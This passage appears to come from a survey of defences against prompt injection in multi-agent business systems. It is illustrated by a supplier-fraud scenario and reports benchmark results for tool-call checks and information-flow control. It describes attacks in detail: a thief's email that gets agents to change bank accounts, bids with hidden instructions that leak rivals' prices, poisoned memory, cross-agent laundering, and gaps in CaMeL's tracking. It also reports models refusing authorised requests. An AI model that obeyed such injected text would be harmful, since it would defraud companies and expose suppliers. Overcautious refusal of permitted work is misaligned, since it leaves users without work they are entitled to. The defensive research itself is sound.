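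2. To open the bids, the intake agent exchanges the task token for a narrower credential. It permits reading, in that one folder, for a few minutes.
3. The thief's email leads the intake agent to ask the records agent for a change of bank account. The task token travels with the request.
4. The records agent asks for a credential to edit the register. The service that issues credentials refuses, because the task does not cover bank details.

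On another day, a buyer phones the supplier, confirms a new account number and opens a task to update the supplier's entry. The records agent receives a credential for that entry. If the thief's email arrives while the credential is valid, the task's limits permit the thief's change, and only the check on the agent's tool call can stop it. That check compares the account number in the tool call with the one the buyer confirmed and rejects the call if they differ.

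All this works only if the records agent has no other way into the register. If it also holds a permanent password, it can bypass the credential service. The task token must also stay with the request. If the records agent opened a new task for every message it received, the thief's request would get the permissions it needed.

Credentials also have to expire. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes checking each call from taking authority away once the agent has finished with it. A system can check every call and still leave the agent with authority it no longer needs. OpenAI warns incident responders that stopping a task may leave its credentials valid elsewhere, and that cancelling a credential does not stop work already under way. The company must therefore be able to stop tasks and cancel credentials.

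### What agent software checks by default

In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Agent Toolkit from the payment company Stripe. The aim was to find out whether, once the model has written a tool call, any program checks the values in it and refuses the call unless a rule allows it. All three limited which tools the model could use, but none checked the values by default.

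When a model calls a tool, LangChain looks it up by name, usually checks the format of the values, and runs it. It requires human approval only if the developer adds that step. LlamaIndex works in much the same way. If the model names a tool that does not exist, LlamaIndex reports the mistake to the model and does not treat it as a security event. Stripe's toolkit lets a developer restrict the kinds of action available and use an API key with limited permissions. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount, customer and payment the model chooses.

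To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a prepared tool call to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain carried it out on a simulated payment system. The audit covers only particular versions and public code, and Stripe's remote server may apply further checks. Mellafe Zuvic does not call the gap a vulnerability, because these toolkits leave the check to the developer. A company that buys an agent built with one of them should therefore ask the developer where the check runs and who wrote it.

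In *SUDOBENCH*, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) traced the code of four related programs that connect agents to chat channels, including OpenClaw, the best known. These programs use the sender's identity mainly to decide whether a message may reach the agent. None gives the model the user's permissions, and the researchers found no code that checks a tool call against those permissions or against the source of the text that prompted it. The model decides what to authorise, except for a few tools reserved for the owner.

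### Leaving the decision to the model

Siu and colleagues then tested how well models make that decision. Their benchmark has 135 pairs of scenarios that differ in a single fact. In one pair, a user asks the agent to read a memo and carry out its action items, one of which is to email a client's contact list to a colleague. In the first version, a header from the surrounding program identifies the memo's author as a verified colleague, so the agent should send the list; in the second, the author is an unverified outsider, so the agent should refuse. Other pairs vary what the user is allowed to do. A model passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so a model that always obeys or always refuses scores zero.

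The averages for ten models were:

| What the model had | Pairs passed | Unauthorised requests refused | Authorised requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about authorisation | 5.8% | 40% | 61% |
| The source of each text and a list of permissions | 49% | 86% | 63% |
| The same, plus a program that blocks every unauthorised call | 63% | 100% | 63% |

Without the information, a model cannot distinguish the two versions of a pair, so the few passes in the first row are luck. The information helps a great deal, but models that had all of it still carried out about one unauthorised request in seven. That failure rate is too high for a register of bank accounts, and a check outside the model would stop these requests.

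The last column shows a different problem, which blocking calls cannot fix. Models failed to complete more than a third of the requests they were supposed to carry out. In 22 percent of 500 such failures, the model refused because the material seemed sensitive. In another 12 percent, it refused because it treated some authorisation as missing when nothing it had read indicated this. A records agent that behaves this way might refuse a change of account that the buyer had confirmed by phone.

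Some of the shortfall comes from the test's limit of five turns. With full information, that limit caused 15 percent of the failures on authorised requests, and excluding those cases raises the completion rate to about 67 percent. Siu and colleagues ran the tests in April and May 2026, and newer models may do better. The ten models differed widely. Given full information, Grok 4.20 refused only 32 percent of unauthorised requests, while GPT-5.4 and three others refused at least 98 percent but completed no more than 61 percent of the authorised ones.

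### A check before each call

Mellafe Zuvic's own remedy is a program called ScopeGate, which sits between the model and its tools. No language model takes part in its decisions. For each call, it works through these steps:

1. If the policy does not list the tool, refuse.
2. If the policy restricts a value, such as the account or the recipient, refuse unless the value is in the allowed set.
3. For payments and refunds, refuse unless the amount is a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
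4. If the tool requires an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request, refuse unless the session has one.
5. Allow a call that has passed every step. If an error occurs anywhere, refuse.

Attack B fails at step 2 because ScopeGate, unlike CheckAccess, receives the account number and compares it with a set of confirmed accounts. The protection comes from that set, so a person still has to do the difficult part of the job, which is to phone the supplier and enter the new account where no agent can write. The check saves more work on payments, where one confirmed account may cover hundreds of invoices.

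In testing, ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it, which used tricks such as invisible characters, look-alike letters, and incorrectly formatted amounts. The tests had exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which checked whether an amount was above the ceiling. The special value "not a number" passed this check because a computer treats any such comparison with it as false.

Mellafe Zuvic also had another model, GLM-5.2, attack ScopeGate 40 times, and told the model the reason for each refusal. GLM-5.2 produced 29 unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate refused them all. Nine other attempts were malformed and two were harmless.

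These zeros mean something different from a model's low attack success rate, because ScopeGate always gives the same answer to the same call. An attacker who finds a hole can use it at will, as the earlier version illustrates. The tests therefore need to cover many kinds of trick, and one attacking model with 40 tries does not. ScopeGate also wrongly refused none of ten legitimate calls, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of wrongful refusals as high as 26 percent.

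### The same request under different permissions

Tests of a whole agent measure both whether the model asks for something harmful and whether the system allows it. Models also vary from run to run. If a researcher tests broad permissions in one run and narrow ones in another, the model may try to delete a file in the first and only read it in the second, and the researcher would wrongly credit the narrow permissions for the safer result. Many runs would average out this variation for the system as a whole, but would not show how the permissions affected any particular request.

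Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, separated the two by recording a request and replaying it. A model read hostile content in the middle of a task and wrote its next request, q. The experiment then submitted exactly that request to a simulated service under four kinds of permission, and reset the service each time. With Iₜ as the set of requests that task t allows, Hagverdiyev defines:

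- C(q, t) = 1 if q ∉ Iₜ, and 0 otherwise. This records that the model has gone outside its task.
- H(q, p, t) = 1 if C(q, t) = 1 and the service carries out q under permission p, and 0 otherwise. This records that harm followed.

Because q is the same throughout, C cannot change from one kind of permission to another. Any difference in H comes from the permissions.

The experiment used 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments, with ten runs for each of five small models that ran on a local computer. With a broad token, which identified the task but did not limit actions or resources, between 8.9 percent (Qwen3 4B) and 37.8 percent (Llama 3.1 8B) of valid decisions led to harm. No valid decisions led to harm with any of the three narrower kinds of token. The models made 2,054 requests outside their tasks. The service carried out 1,649 of these under the broad token, and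 the other 405 failed for reasons unrelated to permissions. Counting every request that had no effect as a success for the narrow tokens would have wrongly included those 405.

Hagverdiyev supplied a list of permitted actions and resources for every scenario. The experiment defines harm as carrying out a request that is not on the list, and the narrow tokens make the service refuse all such requests. A correct implementation therefore had to score zero, as Hagverdiyev acknowledges. The result shows only that the mechanism works with a good list. The experiment did not test whether a company can write such lists for thousands of real tasks, or how often they would be too broad or too narrow.

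The use of small models matters less here than in most studies, because a stronger model would change how often bad requests occur but not how the service answers them. It matters more for how the restrictions affect ordinary work, which the experiment barely measured. After a refusal, the models went on to do something harmless in 54 to 100 percent of cases, but Hagverdiyev did not check whether they finished the task. A small additional test used six tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in the data an agent reads. The attack succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with broad permissions and in none of 24 with narrow ones. The agent completed the user's task in only five of the runs with broad permissions and six of those with narrow ones, too few to show how much the restrictions interfere with ordinary work.

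Two of the narrower kinds had extra features that made no difference. One tied the token to a secret key, so that a thief who copied the token could not use it. This feature had no effect in the main experiment because no token was stolen. It protects against thefts like the one at Salesloft, unless the thief also gets the key.

### Who decides what a task needs

Operators can write the limits themselves. Calvanese and colleagues propose rules called frames, which may apply to a type of agent, a process or the whole organisation. An organisation can also turn a general rule into local ones. If the manufacturer wants to spend at most 50,000 euros a day and has five payments agents, it can allow each of them 10,000 a day, which also addresses the problem of many small payments adding up. Calvanese and colleagues argue that a local frame limits the damage if someone takes over an agent, because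 the agent can see and do only what its part of the process requires.

One of their research challenges, however, is to design rewards that encourage agents to comply, and they expect agents to learn which parts of a frame matter less. That might make an agent better to work with, but a limit the agent can disregard provides no protection once an attacker influences its decisions.

Writing limits by hand is laborious, so other researchers derive them from the user's request. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, arrange permissions in a hierarchy and look for the smallest set that a task requires. A task may have more than one such set. For example, if the intake agent needs a delivery date from one supplier's quote, the system might offer two suitable permissions, one to read all of that supplier's mail and one to read all documents about the order. Neither includes the other.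 The first exposes the supplier's old letters, and the second exposes its rivals' bids. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope chooses between such sets with an optimisation program that assigns weights to permissions, and that its description does not discuss whether the best solution is unique. Whoever sets the weights may therefore be deciding whether attack A is possible.

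*Progent* (2025) describes a system in which a language model reads the user's request and writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with what values. A conventional program then enforces the rules. The model can also revise the rules based on the results of tool calls, which makes the system more flexible and, as discussed below, easier to attack.

Sharma and colleagues take the decision away from the agent altogether. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of her balance at Citi from her account at Chase. No permission written in advance can contain the right amount, because it depends on the balance. In their system, Chase receives the user's request directly and uses its own language model to work out the call it should expect:

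transfer(user, Citi, balance(user) / 4).

Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent cannot alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a $100 payment to Citi but blocks a $101 payment to Citi or a $100 payment to anyone else. In tests, the system accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 hostile calls.

Hagverdiyev points out that a blocked call opens a dialogue asking the user for permission, so a careless user can still approve it. The 100 legitimate tasks had been reworded. Only 71 of the originals went through without a question to the user, because the others left out necessary details. Sharma and colleagues assume that requests are unambiguous and that users review them carefully, which fits a request like "pay a quarter of my balance" better than "deal with today's supplier mail". They also assume that each server gives correct information about its own data.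 If a thief's account is already in the manufacturer's register, a payment to that account is what the bank should expect.

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) returns to capabilities, the solution Hardy preferred. Before each call, a policy program decides whether to issue a signed token for one action on one resource, in one session and for one declared purpose. In the paper's banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers a single call, and the agent must already have permission to look up the balance.

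An agent can pass a token to another agent, but the permission can only shrink. If a parent token has action a, resource r, remaining calls b, expiry time e and remaining number of handovers d, a child token must satisfy

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d.

The intake agent therefore cannot give the records agent a permission that the intake agent itself lacks. This does not prevent attack B, in which the records agent uses its own permission to edit the register. For that case, AgentCap checks where important values come from. If the new account number appears only in untrusted content, such as the thief's email, the policy program refuses to issue the token.

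Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on a second benchmark, InjecAgent. The attack success rates below are shares of attacked test cases:

| Benchmark and model | Attack success, without and with AgentCap | User's task completed under attack, without and with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
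| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 69.9% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 69.9% |

The drop in the share of tasks completed was larger on AgentDojo when nobody was attacking, at 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. Some successful attacks against GPT-4o only made the agent write something false, which a check on tool calls does not cover. Others used values the policy did not protect, or reached the agent through a field nobody had marked as untrusted.

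On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent stopped attacks about as well as AgentCap but completed fewer tasks (68 percent versus 78 percent without attacks, and 60 percent versus 75 percent with them). The model that wrote Progent's rules often allowed only values it had anticipated from the request, so legitimate calls failed. But the comparison gives AgentCap an advantage, because its creators could read the task descriptions while writing a policy for each area of the benchmark, whereas Progent's model wrote rules as each task came in. A purchasing department that writes its own policies will know its work but won't have a complete list of next year's tasks. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each test once and have not yet tried attackers who adapt to the policy.

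### When the model sets its own limits

Suppose the intake agent may request more permissions when its task needs them. It reads the thief's email, concludes that it can't finish without changing a bank account, and asks for permission to have that done. If the same model also decides what the task needs, it will probably grant the request for the same reason it asked. Mellafe Zuvic calls such a design circular, because an injection that corrupts the call can also corrupt the scope.

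*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's rules may become looser after the model has read a hostile tool result. According to Hagverdiyev, a revised version of Progent uses a logical check to tell whether an update narrows or widens the agent's permissions, and requires approval for anything wider. This stops a compromised agent from widening its own permissions if the approver has not relied on the agent's account of why it needs more.

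Another approach is to set the limits before the model reads anything from outside. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that sets the maximum authority for the whole task before any text from project files or tool output is available. The main agent can give its helpers part of that authority but cannot exceed the maximum. This protects the limits only if the user's request contains no untrusted content. If a clerk pastes a supplier's email into the request, the model reads that untrusted text while it is deciding what to allow.

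Limits set before a task starts also cannot cover needs that first appear in the mail. A genuine letter about a new bank account may arrive while the agent is comparing quotes, and that task should not expand to include it. OpenAI advises pausing in such cases to get a new decision instead of silently widening access. In the supplier example, the agent would put the letter in a queue for a buyer, who would phone the supplier and open a separate task.

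Mellafe Zuvic's rule goes further and forbids using a model's output in any part of a policy, even one that people prepare long before the agent runs. That is stricter than the argument about circularity requires. The thief's email in March cannot affect rules that a model drafted from the purchasing manual in January, and an employee can review the draft in between. The stricter rule does protect a company if the employee approves the draft without reading it or if someone has altered the manual.

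### Harm within the task

Most of these controls do not stop Attack A. The intake agent's task allows it both to read every bid and to write to the supplier, and no one can list every acceptable reply in advance for the check on the call to use.

Permissions can also fail to stop an agent from repeating an action. In one of Hagverdiyev's pilot tests, an agent made a legitimate payment twice, and the permissions allowed it because they covered the action and the payee but not the number of payments. AgentCap's limit on calls per token would help, as long as the agent can't get another token for the same invoice. ScopeGate's step 4 checks only that an idempotency key exists, so the payment system still has to detect that two requests are for the same invoice. It can't do that if each request has a new key.

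A check that works correctly can also give the wrong result if it relies on false information. If a buyer confirms a thief's bank account by calling a phone number from the thief's email, the account joins the set of confirmed accounts, and every later payment to it passes the check.

### Guidance and standards

OpenAI's guide for security managers, published in August 2026, describes practice without measuring it. Its most useful advice is to place each control close to the effect it is meant to limit. The payment system should enforce payment limits, and the system that holds the records should apply its own rules, because these checks still work when something has gone wrong at an earlier step. The guide allows a second model to review actions and recommend that a person look at them, but says this review should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

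American standards work is at an early stage. NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). NIST asked for information on agent security by 9 March and for comments on a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation by 2 April. The law firm Pillsbury reported that NIST also planned listening sessions with the financial, health care and education sectors. By August, OpenAI had cited a summary of the responses.

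The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has a more specific document. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes good practice for identifying agents and granting them access, using existing standards, including OAuth, rather than a new protocol. OpenAI's guide listed it as a draft by individuals. By 9 September, an IETF working group had adopted it and replaced it with a working-group draft, which is not yet a standard.

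Existing standards can express fairly precise permissions. Sharma and colleagues mention an OAuth extension that lets a permission include specific values such as an amount and a payee, though each call then needs its own approval. But Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao note that MCP's authorisation rules cover access to a server and do not standardise checks on the purpose of a call or the origin of its values. A manufacturer can use these standards to issue and verify its task tokens, but its purchasing department must still decide what each kind of task allows and who may confirm a new bank account.

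## Controlling where data may flow

Attack A stays within the intake agent's task, so to stop it the manufacturer needs rules that apply to the contents of the bids wherever the agent puts them. Information-flow control provides these rules: it labels data by origin and secrecy, and restricts where labelled data may go and what it may influence. It covers the provenance graph, which is one of the two graphs that Surapani and colleagues describe and the one that RBAC leaves out.

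### Labels and the two rules

In 1976, Dorothy Denning described a computer system by its security classes, a relation that determines which classes data may flow between, and in which direction, and an operator that gives the class of data computed from two classes. Her axioms make the classes a lattice, in which any two classes have a least upper bound, the least restrictive class that is at least as strict as both. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) treats these axioms as the theoretical foundation for models such as Bell-LaPadula, which protects secrecy by preventing secret data from flowing to a destination that is not entitled to it. Biba's model protects integrity by preventing untrusted data from influencing anything that requires trusted input.

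Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied both ideas to AI agents. In a version that suits the supplier example, each value has a label (R, i), where R is the set of parties who may read the value and i is T for trusted or U for untrusted. A result computed from two values gets the label

(R₁, i₁) ⊔ (R₂, i₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, i), where i is T if both inputs are T, and U otherwise.

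Only parties who may read both inputs may read the result, and a single untrusted input makes the result untrusted. Two rules apply before each tool call:

- *Secrecy.* The agent may send a value to a set of recipients Q only if Q ⊆ R.
- *Integrity.* The agent may take a consequential action, such as changing a bank account, only if the decision to take it and the values it uses are trusted.

### Attacks A and B with labels

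In attack A, suppose Supplier 1 is the attacker and Supplier 2 is a rival. The purchasing manager asks the intake agent to answer the day's quotes.

| Value | Who may read it | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's request | Anyone | T |
| Supplier 1's quote, with hidden instructions | Manufacturer, Supplier 1 | U |
| Supplier 2's quote | Manufacturer, Supplier 2 | U |
| A reply written after reading all of these | Manufacturer | U |

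The secrecy rule blocks the reply to Supplier 1, even if the model has obeyed every hidden instruction, because Supplier 1 is not among the reply's permitted readers. However, the label depends on what the agent has read, so a reply that only thanked Supplier 1 for its quote would have the same label and also be blocked. With a separate session for each supplier, the reply's label combines only the labels of the request and Supplier 1's own quote, so Supplier 1 may read the reply.

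For attack B, the trust part of the label matters:

| Step | Attack B | Honest change of account |
|---|---|---|
| Where the account number comes from | The thief's email: U | A buyer types it into a form after phoning the supplier: T |
| Request to the records agent | U | T |
| Update of the register | Refused | Allowed, and the new entry is T |
| Next payment | Goes to the old, correct account | Goes to the new account |

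The integrity rule also stops the version of attack B in which the thief makes a polite request, because the email is untrusted whether or not it contains an injection. Filters that look for injected instructions can miss such an email. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant false data instead of instructions. One filter detected 326 of 935 injected instructions but none of the 108 false-data attacks, half of which succeeded. None succeeded under the strictest setting of CaMeL, a flow-control system.

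The supplier's invoice is also untrusted, so the integrity rule would block every payment if nobody could change a label. The manufacturer makes the invoice trusted by approving it, which is called endorsement. The corresponding step for secrecy, declassification, lets more parties read a value. Companies already take both kinds of step, for instance when they approve an invoice or tell a bidder that it has lost. With information-flow control, they must decide exactly where these steps occur.

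### Choosing actions before reading the mail

Labels spread quickly in a language model, because the safe label for its output combines the labels of everything in the context window. Once the intake agent has read one supplier's email, all its later decisions are untrusted, and the integrity rule blocks every consequential action.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) collect designs that avoid this by limiting what untrusted text can affect. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can be reliably safe, at least with current models, so each design gives up some flexibility.

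In the *action-selector* pattern, the model only translates a request into one of several predefined actions and never sees the result. A customer service agent, for example, might only be able to send a link to the customer's last order or point to the password settings. If the intake agent worked this way, a hostile message could make it choose the wrong action but could not add "send all bids" to the list.

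In the *plan-then-execute* pattern, the agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans one call to read the calendar and another to email the boss. An injection in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can still change what the email contains.

A third pattern works well for comparing quotes. A separate model reads each quote and may return only a number, and an ordinary program ranks the numbers. A hostile quote can still contain a false price, as it could have anyway, but it can't copy prices from the other quotes or affect how those quotes are read.

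### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues' CaMeL (2025), a system from Google DeepMind, takes planning further by having a model write a complete program. It builds on a proposal by Willison from 2023 to divide the work between two models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A *privileged planner* receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a Python program for the task. It never sees what the tools return.
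2. An *interpreter* runs the program and stores each tool's result in a variable.
3. When the program needs to extract something from a text, it calls a *quarantined reader*, a model that has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from and who may read it, including values computed from others.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the policy for that tool.

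Suppose the manager asks for a comparison of the day's quotes, and the thief's email is among them. The planner has already written a program that reads messages, extracts prices and sorts them. The email might make the reader return a nonsensical price, but the program contains no step that contacts the records agent, so Attack B fails at this point even without a policy.

Attack A is harder to stop, because the manager's request may require reading all the bids and replying to each supplier. If the program gives the reader all the bids and has it draft a reply, Supplier 1's quote can make the reader include its rivals' prices, and the program will send the draft as planned unless the policy check in step 5 blocks it.

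*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two injections succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation on AgentDojo, a benchmark whose 97 ordinary tasks involve an office suite, a bank, a travel agency and a Slack workspace. In one, the user had told the agent to make a payment by following the instructions in a document, which the attacker had changed. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review, and the benchmark counted this as a successful attack.

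*ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL is also much slower than defences based on filters or prompts, because writing a program takes more text than choosing a tool.

### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, which plans as it goes and uses labels to decide what the planner may see. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the planner's context, FIDES hides the data in a variable. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. If it opens the variable, its context takes on the stricter label, and it may be barred from some actions.

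FIDES has a quarantined reader too, and can restrict what the reader returns. For example, the planner can require a yes or no answer on whether an email asks for a meeting. That answer still comes from untrusted text, but it conveys only one bit and so can't carry injected instructions. A company may therefore choose to let the planner act on it.

Counting bits works well against injection, but it doesn't measure what depends on the answer. If the planner asks whether a letter announces a new bank account and changes the account whenever the reader answers yes, one bit is enough for attack B to succeed.

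In Costa and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its policies off. With the policies on, none succeeded against either. The policies therefore account for the zero, and what FIDES adds is the ability to get more work done under them. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking:

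| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, policies on | FIDES, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The banking tasks are the closest to the supplier example, and even FIDES completed little more than half as many of them as the unprotected agent. Some of the loss came from GPT-4o handling variables poorly. FIDES completed 41 percent of travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68 percent with o1, a stronger model.

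### Passing data to another agent

CaMeL and FIDES each protect one agent, but attack B passes through three agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that a group of agents can be insecure even if every member runs CaMeL. In their demonstration, a user asked a main agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The main agent got the data from a database agent, had its reader summarise them, and put the summary into an instruction to a notification agent. An attacker had planted a command in the database. The notification agent treated the whole message as a request from its user, so its planner read the command and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

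Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it crosses from one agent to the next. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into two parts. One part is the instruction, which may not depend on anything a tool has returned. The other part carries all other values with their labels, and the receiving planner cannot see those values.

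They tested five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. Averaged over the models, attacks succeeded in 12.9 percent of cases without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance work, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two.

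These experiments used no policies on data, and without one attack B could still succeed. Suppose the manager tells the intake agent to pass on any changes of bank account. Under multi-CaMeL, the intake agent's instruction to the records agent would be "update this supplier's account with the value provided", and the thief's account number would travel in the separate channel. The records agent would save the thief's number even though nobody had hijacked either agent's plan. Only the integrity rule on the update tool would prevent this.

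Multi-CaMeL also assumes a hierarchy in which one agent calls another as a tool. A supplier's agent is outside the manufacturer's hierarchy, so the manufacturer should treat everything the agent sends as data.

### Keeping data for later

An agent with memory can come to treat untrusted data as trusted. In an example from *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and keep the details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and hidden instructions. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. If the agent's notes have lost their labels, the planner may read the instructions as its own memory, or the payment may go to the attacker even though the plan is correct.

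SPA stores each result as a value, a label and a short description. On Tuesday the planner sees only the description, which indicates that an invoice is available. It writes a complete plan in a small language with only six kinds of step, and a checker works through the labels before anything runs. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* described in 1977 how a compiler could check flows in advance. In the invoice example, the checker finds that an untrusted account number would reach the payment tool, and rejects the plan. The planner gets no second try, because it could learn from repeated rejections how to get an unsafe plan accepted.

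The same treatment would help with a poisoned note giving a supplier permission to see competing offers, because the note would still be untrusted months later.

On AgentDojo, the flow checks reduced the share of completed tasks from 53.0 to 29.0 percent, while attack success, already low at 0.4 percent, fell to zero. On a version that spreads each task over several requests, completion fell from 62.5 to 35.3 percent and attack success from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Girrens and Wang used a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, but it was not the main reason for the drop in completed tasks. The checker rejected about half the plans on the original benchmark, mostly because they passed a tool's untrusted output to a tool that required trusted input. Unless someone had endorsed it, an honest supplier's invoice would fail the check for the same reason as the thief's.

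### What AgentDojo can and cannot measure

With the flow checks, attack success fell only from 0.4 percent to zero, while completed tasks fell by nearly half. The low initial rate reflects the benchmark as much as the agent. The benchmark's standard attacks are instructions planted in text that SPA's planner never reads, so the flow checks had little left to stop. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that these attacks hardly test poisoned memory. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any protection, but they warn that this does not make it immune to stronger, adaptive attacks.

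Garby and colleagues examined how much flow control contributes to stopping attacks in the banking tasks. They sorted 144 combinations of a task and an attack. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool call that a plan for the user's task would never contain, so fixing the plan in advance is normally enough to stop it. Only the other 47 test whether the system controls the data. A result of zero successful attacks across all 144 can therefore make a system's data policies look better tested than they are.

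AgentDojo also has problems measuring usefulness. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that some injections overwrite information the task needs, such as the bill the agent must pay, so the agent could not complete the task under any defence. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

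Even so, several groups have found that agents complete far fewer tasks under strict policies. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two models. It completed 67 and 71 percent of the tasks without policies, but only 37.5 percent with policies, whichever model it used.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object to comparing agents by how many benchmark tasks they complete. Agents without labels complete more, but a careful company would make them ask a person before every consequential action. The researchers therefore counted the tasks each agent could finish without asking anyone. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask each time finished 24.3 percent of tasks this way, FIDES 50.1 percent, and Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the policies, 59.1 percent. This is the fairer comparison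 for the records agent, which nobody should leave to change bank accounts unsupervised. It is less fair for a low-risk job where a company would accept an occasional mistake.

### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted content cannot add a step to the plan and that every tool call complies with the policies. These guarantees hold if the labels are correct at the source, the policies are complete, and no data goes untracked. CaMeL and FIDES treat the user's request as trusted, so an email that a clerk pastes into a request bypasses the protection.

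A fixed plan still passes on false content, such as a quoted price the supplier does not intend to honour. A hostile email can also make the quarantined reader return an empty summary.

FIDES does not prevent leaks through the agent's choices. It guarantees what Costa and colleagues call explicit secrecy, which covers the direct movement of data but not what an observer can infer from the agent's actions. If the intake agent asks Supplier 1 for a better price only when a rival has offered less, Supplier 1 can infer something about the rival's bid from the request. To prevent this, the manufacturer would have to forbid almost any contact with suppliers after the agent has read a bid.

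The tracking itself can contain mistakes. Garby and colleagues found that when a program inserted an untrusted value into a piece of text, CaMeL could treat the result as trusted. They also describe a subtler gap in how it handles choices:

1. Variables *a* and *b* both start out true, with no secrecy label.
2. If a rival's bid is below 50 euros, the program sets *a* to false. CaMeL then labels *a* as secret.
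3. If *a* is still true, the program sets *b* to false.

If the bid is below 50 euros, the program skips the change to *b*, so *b* stays true. If the bid is higher, *b* becomes false. In both cases *b* is unlabelled, so the program may send it to anyone, even though it reveals whether the bid is below 50 euros. A supplier can't write this program, because the planner never reads the supplier's text. The gap matters more to a company that wants to rely on the tracking no matter what program the planner writes.

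Garby and colleagues therefore built their own system and used a computer to check the proof of its guarantee. The system guarantees that changing secret or untrusted inputs cannot change what an observer sees if that observer is not allowed to depend on them, unless the program explicitly endorses something. The guarantee does not cover whether the program finishes. Their agent completed 75 percent of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, and 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded across three models.

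Correct tracking also doesn't help if the policy is wrong. Kolluri and colleagues allow a message to go out if its recipients may read the data *or* if a trusted context produced the decision to send it. The second condition is meant for users who deliberately share something. In attack A, the manager's own request leads to the decision to reply, so the policy would let the stolen prices through unless it also required the text of the reply to be trusted. For replies to bidders, the manufacturer should require the first condition. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds that CaMeL's policies are "temporally local", so they are poorly suited to rules about the order of events, such as holding a payment until somebody has confirmed a new account.

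Someone also has to decide when data may leave. The result of the comparison depends on every bid, so by default only the manufacturer may read it. This means the agent can't tell suppliers that they have lost. Once bidding has closed, the manufacturer could declassify the word "accepted" or "rejected" and keep the prices secret. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to let their agent request a general release of private data, because whether a release is appropriate depends so much on the situation. Instead, a person decides whether to approve each message that breaks the policy.

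### When the supplier's letter determines the next step

These designs are hardest to apply to the processes companies most want agents for. In the procurement example from Calvanese and colleagues, a buyer's agent evaluates suppliers' quotes and awards the contract, so its next step has to depend on what the suppliers write. Costa and colleagues classified the AgentDojo tasks by whether the right sequence of actions depends on data the agent finds while working. It did in 44 percent of banking tasks and 43 percent of Slack tasks, but only 5 percent of office tasks.

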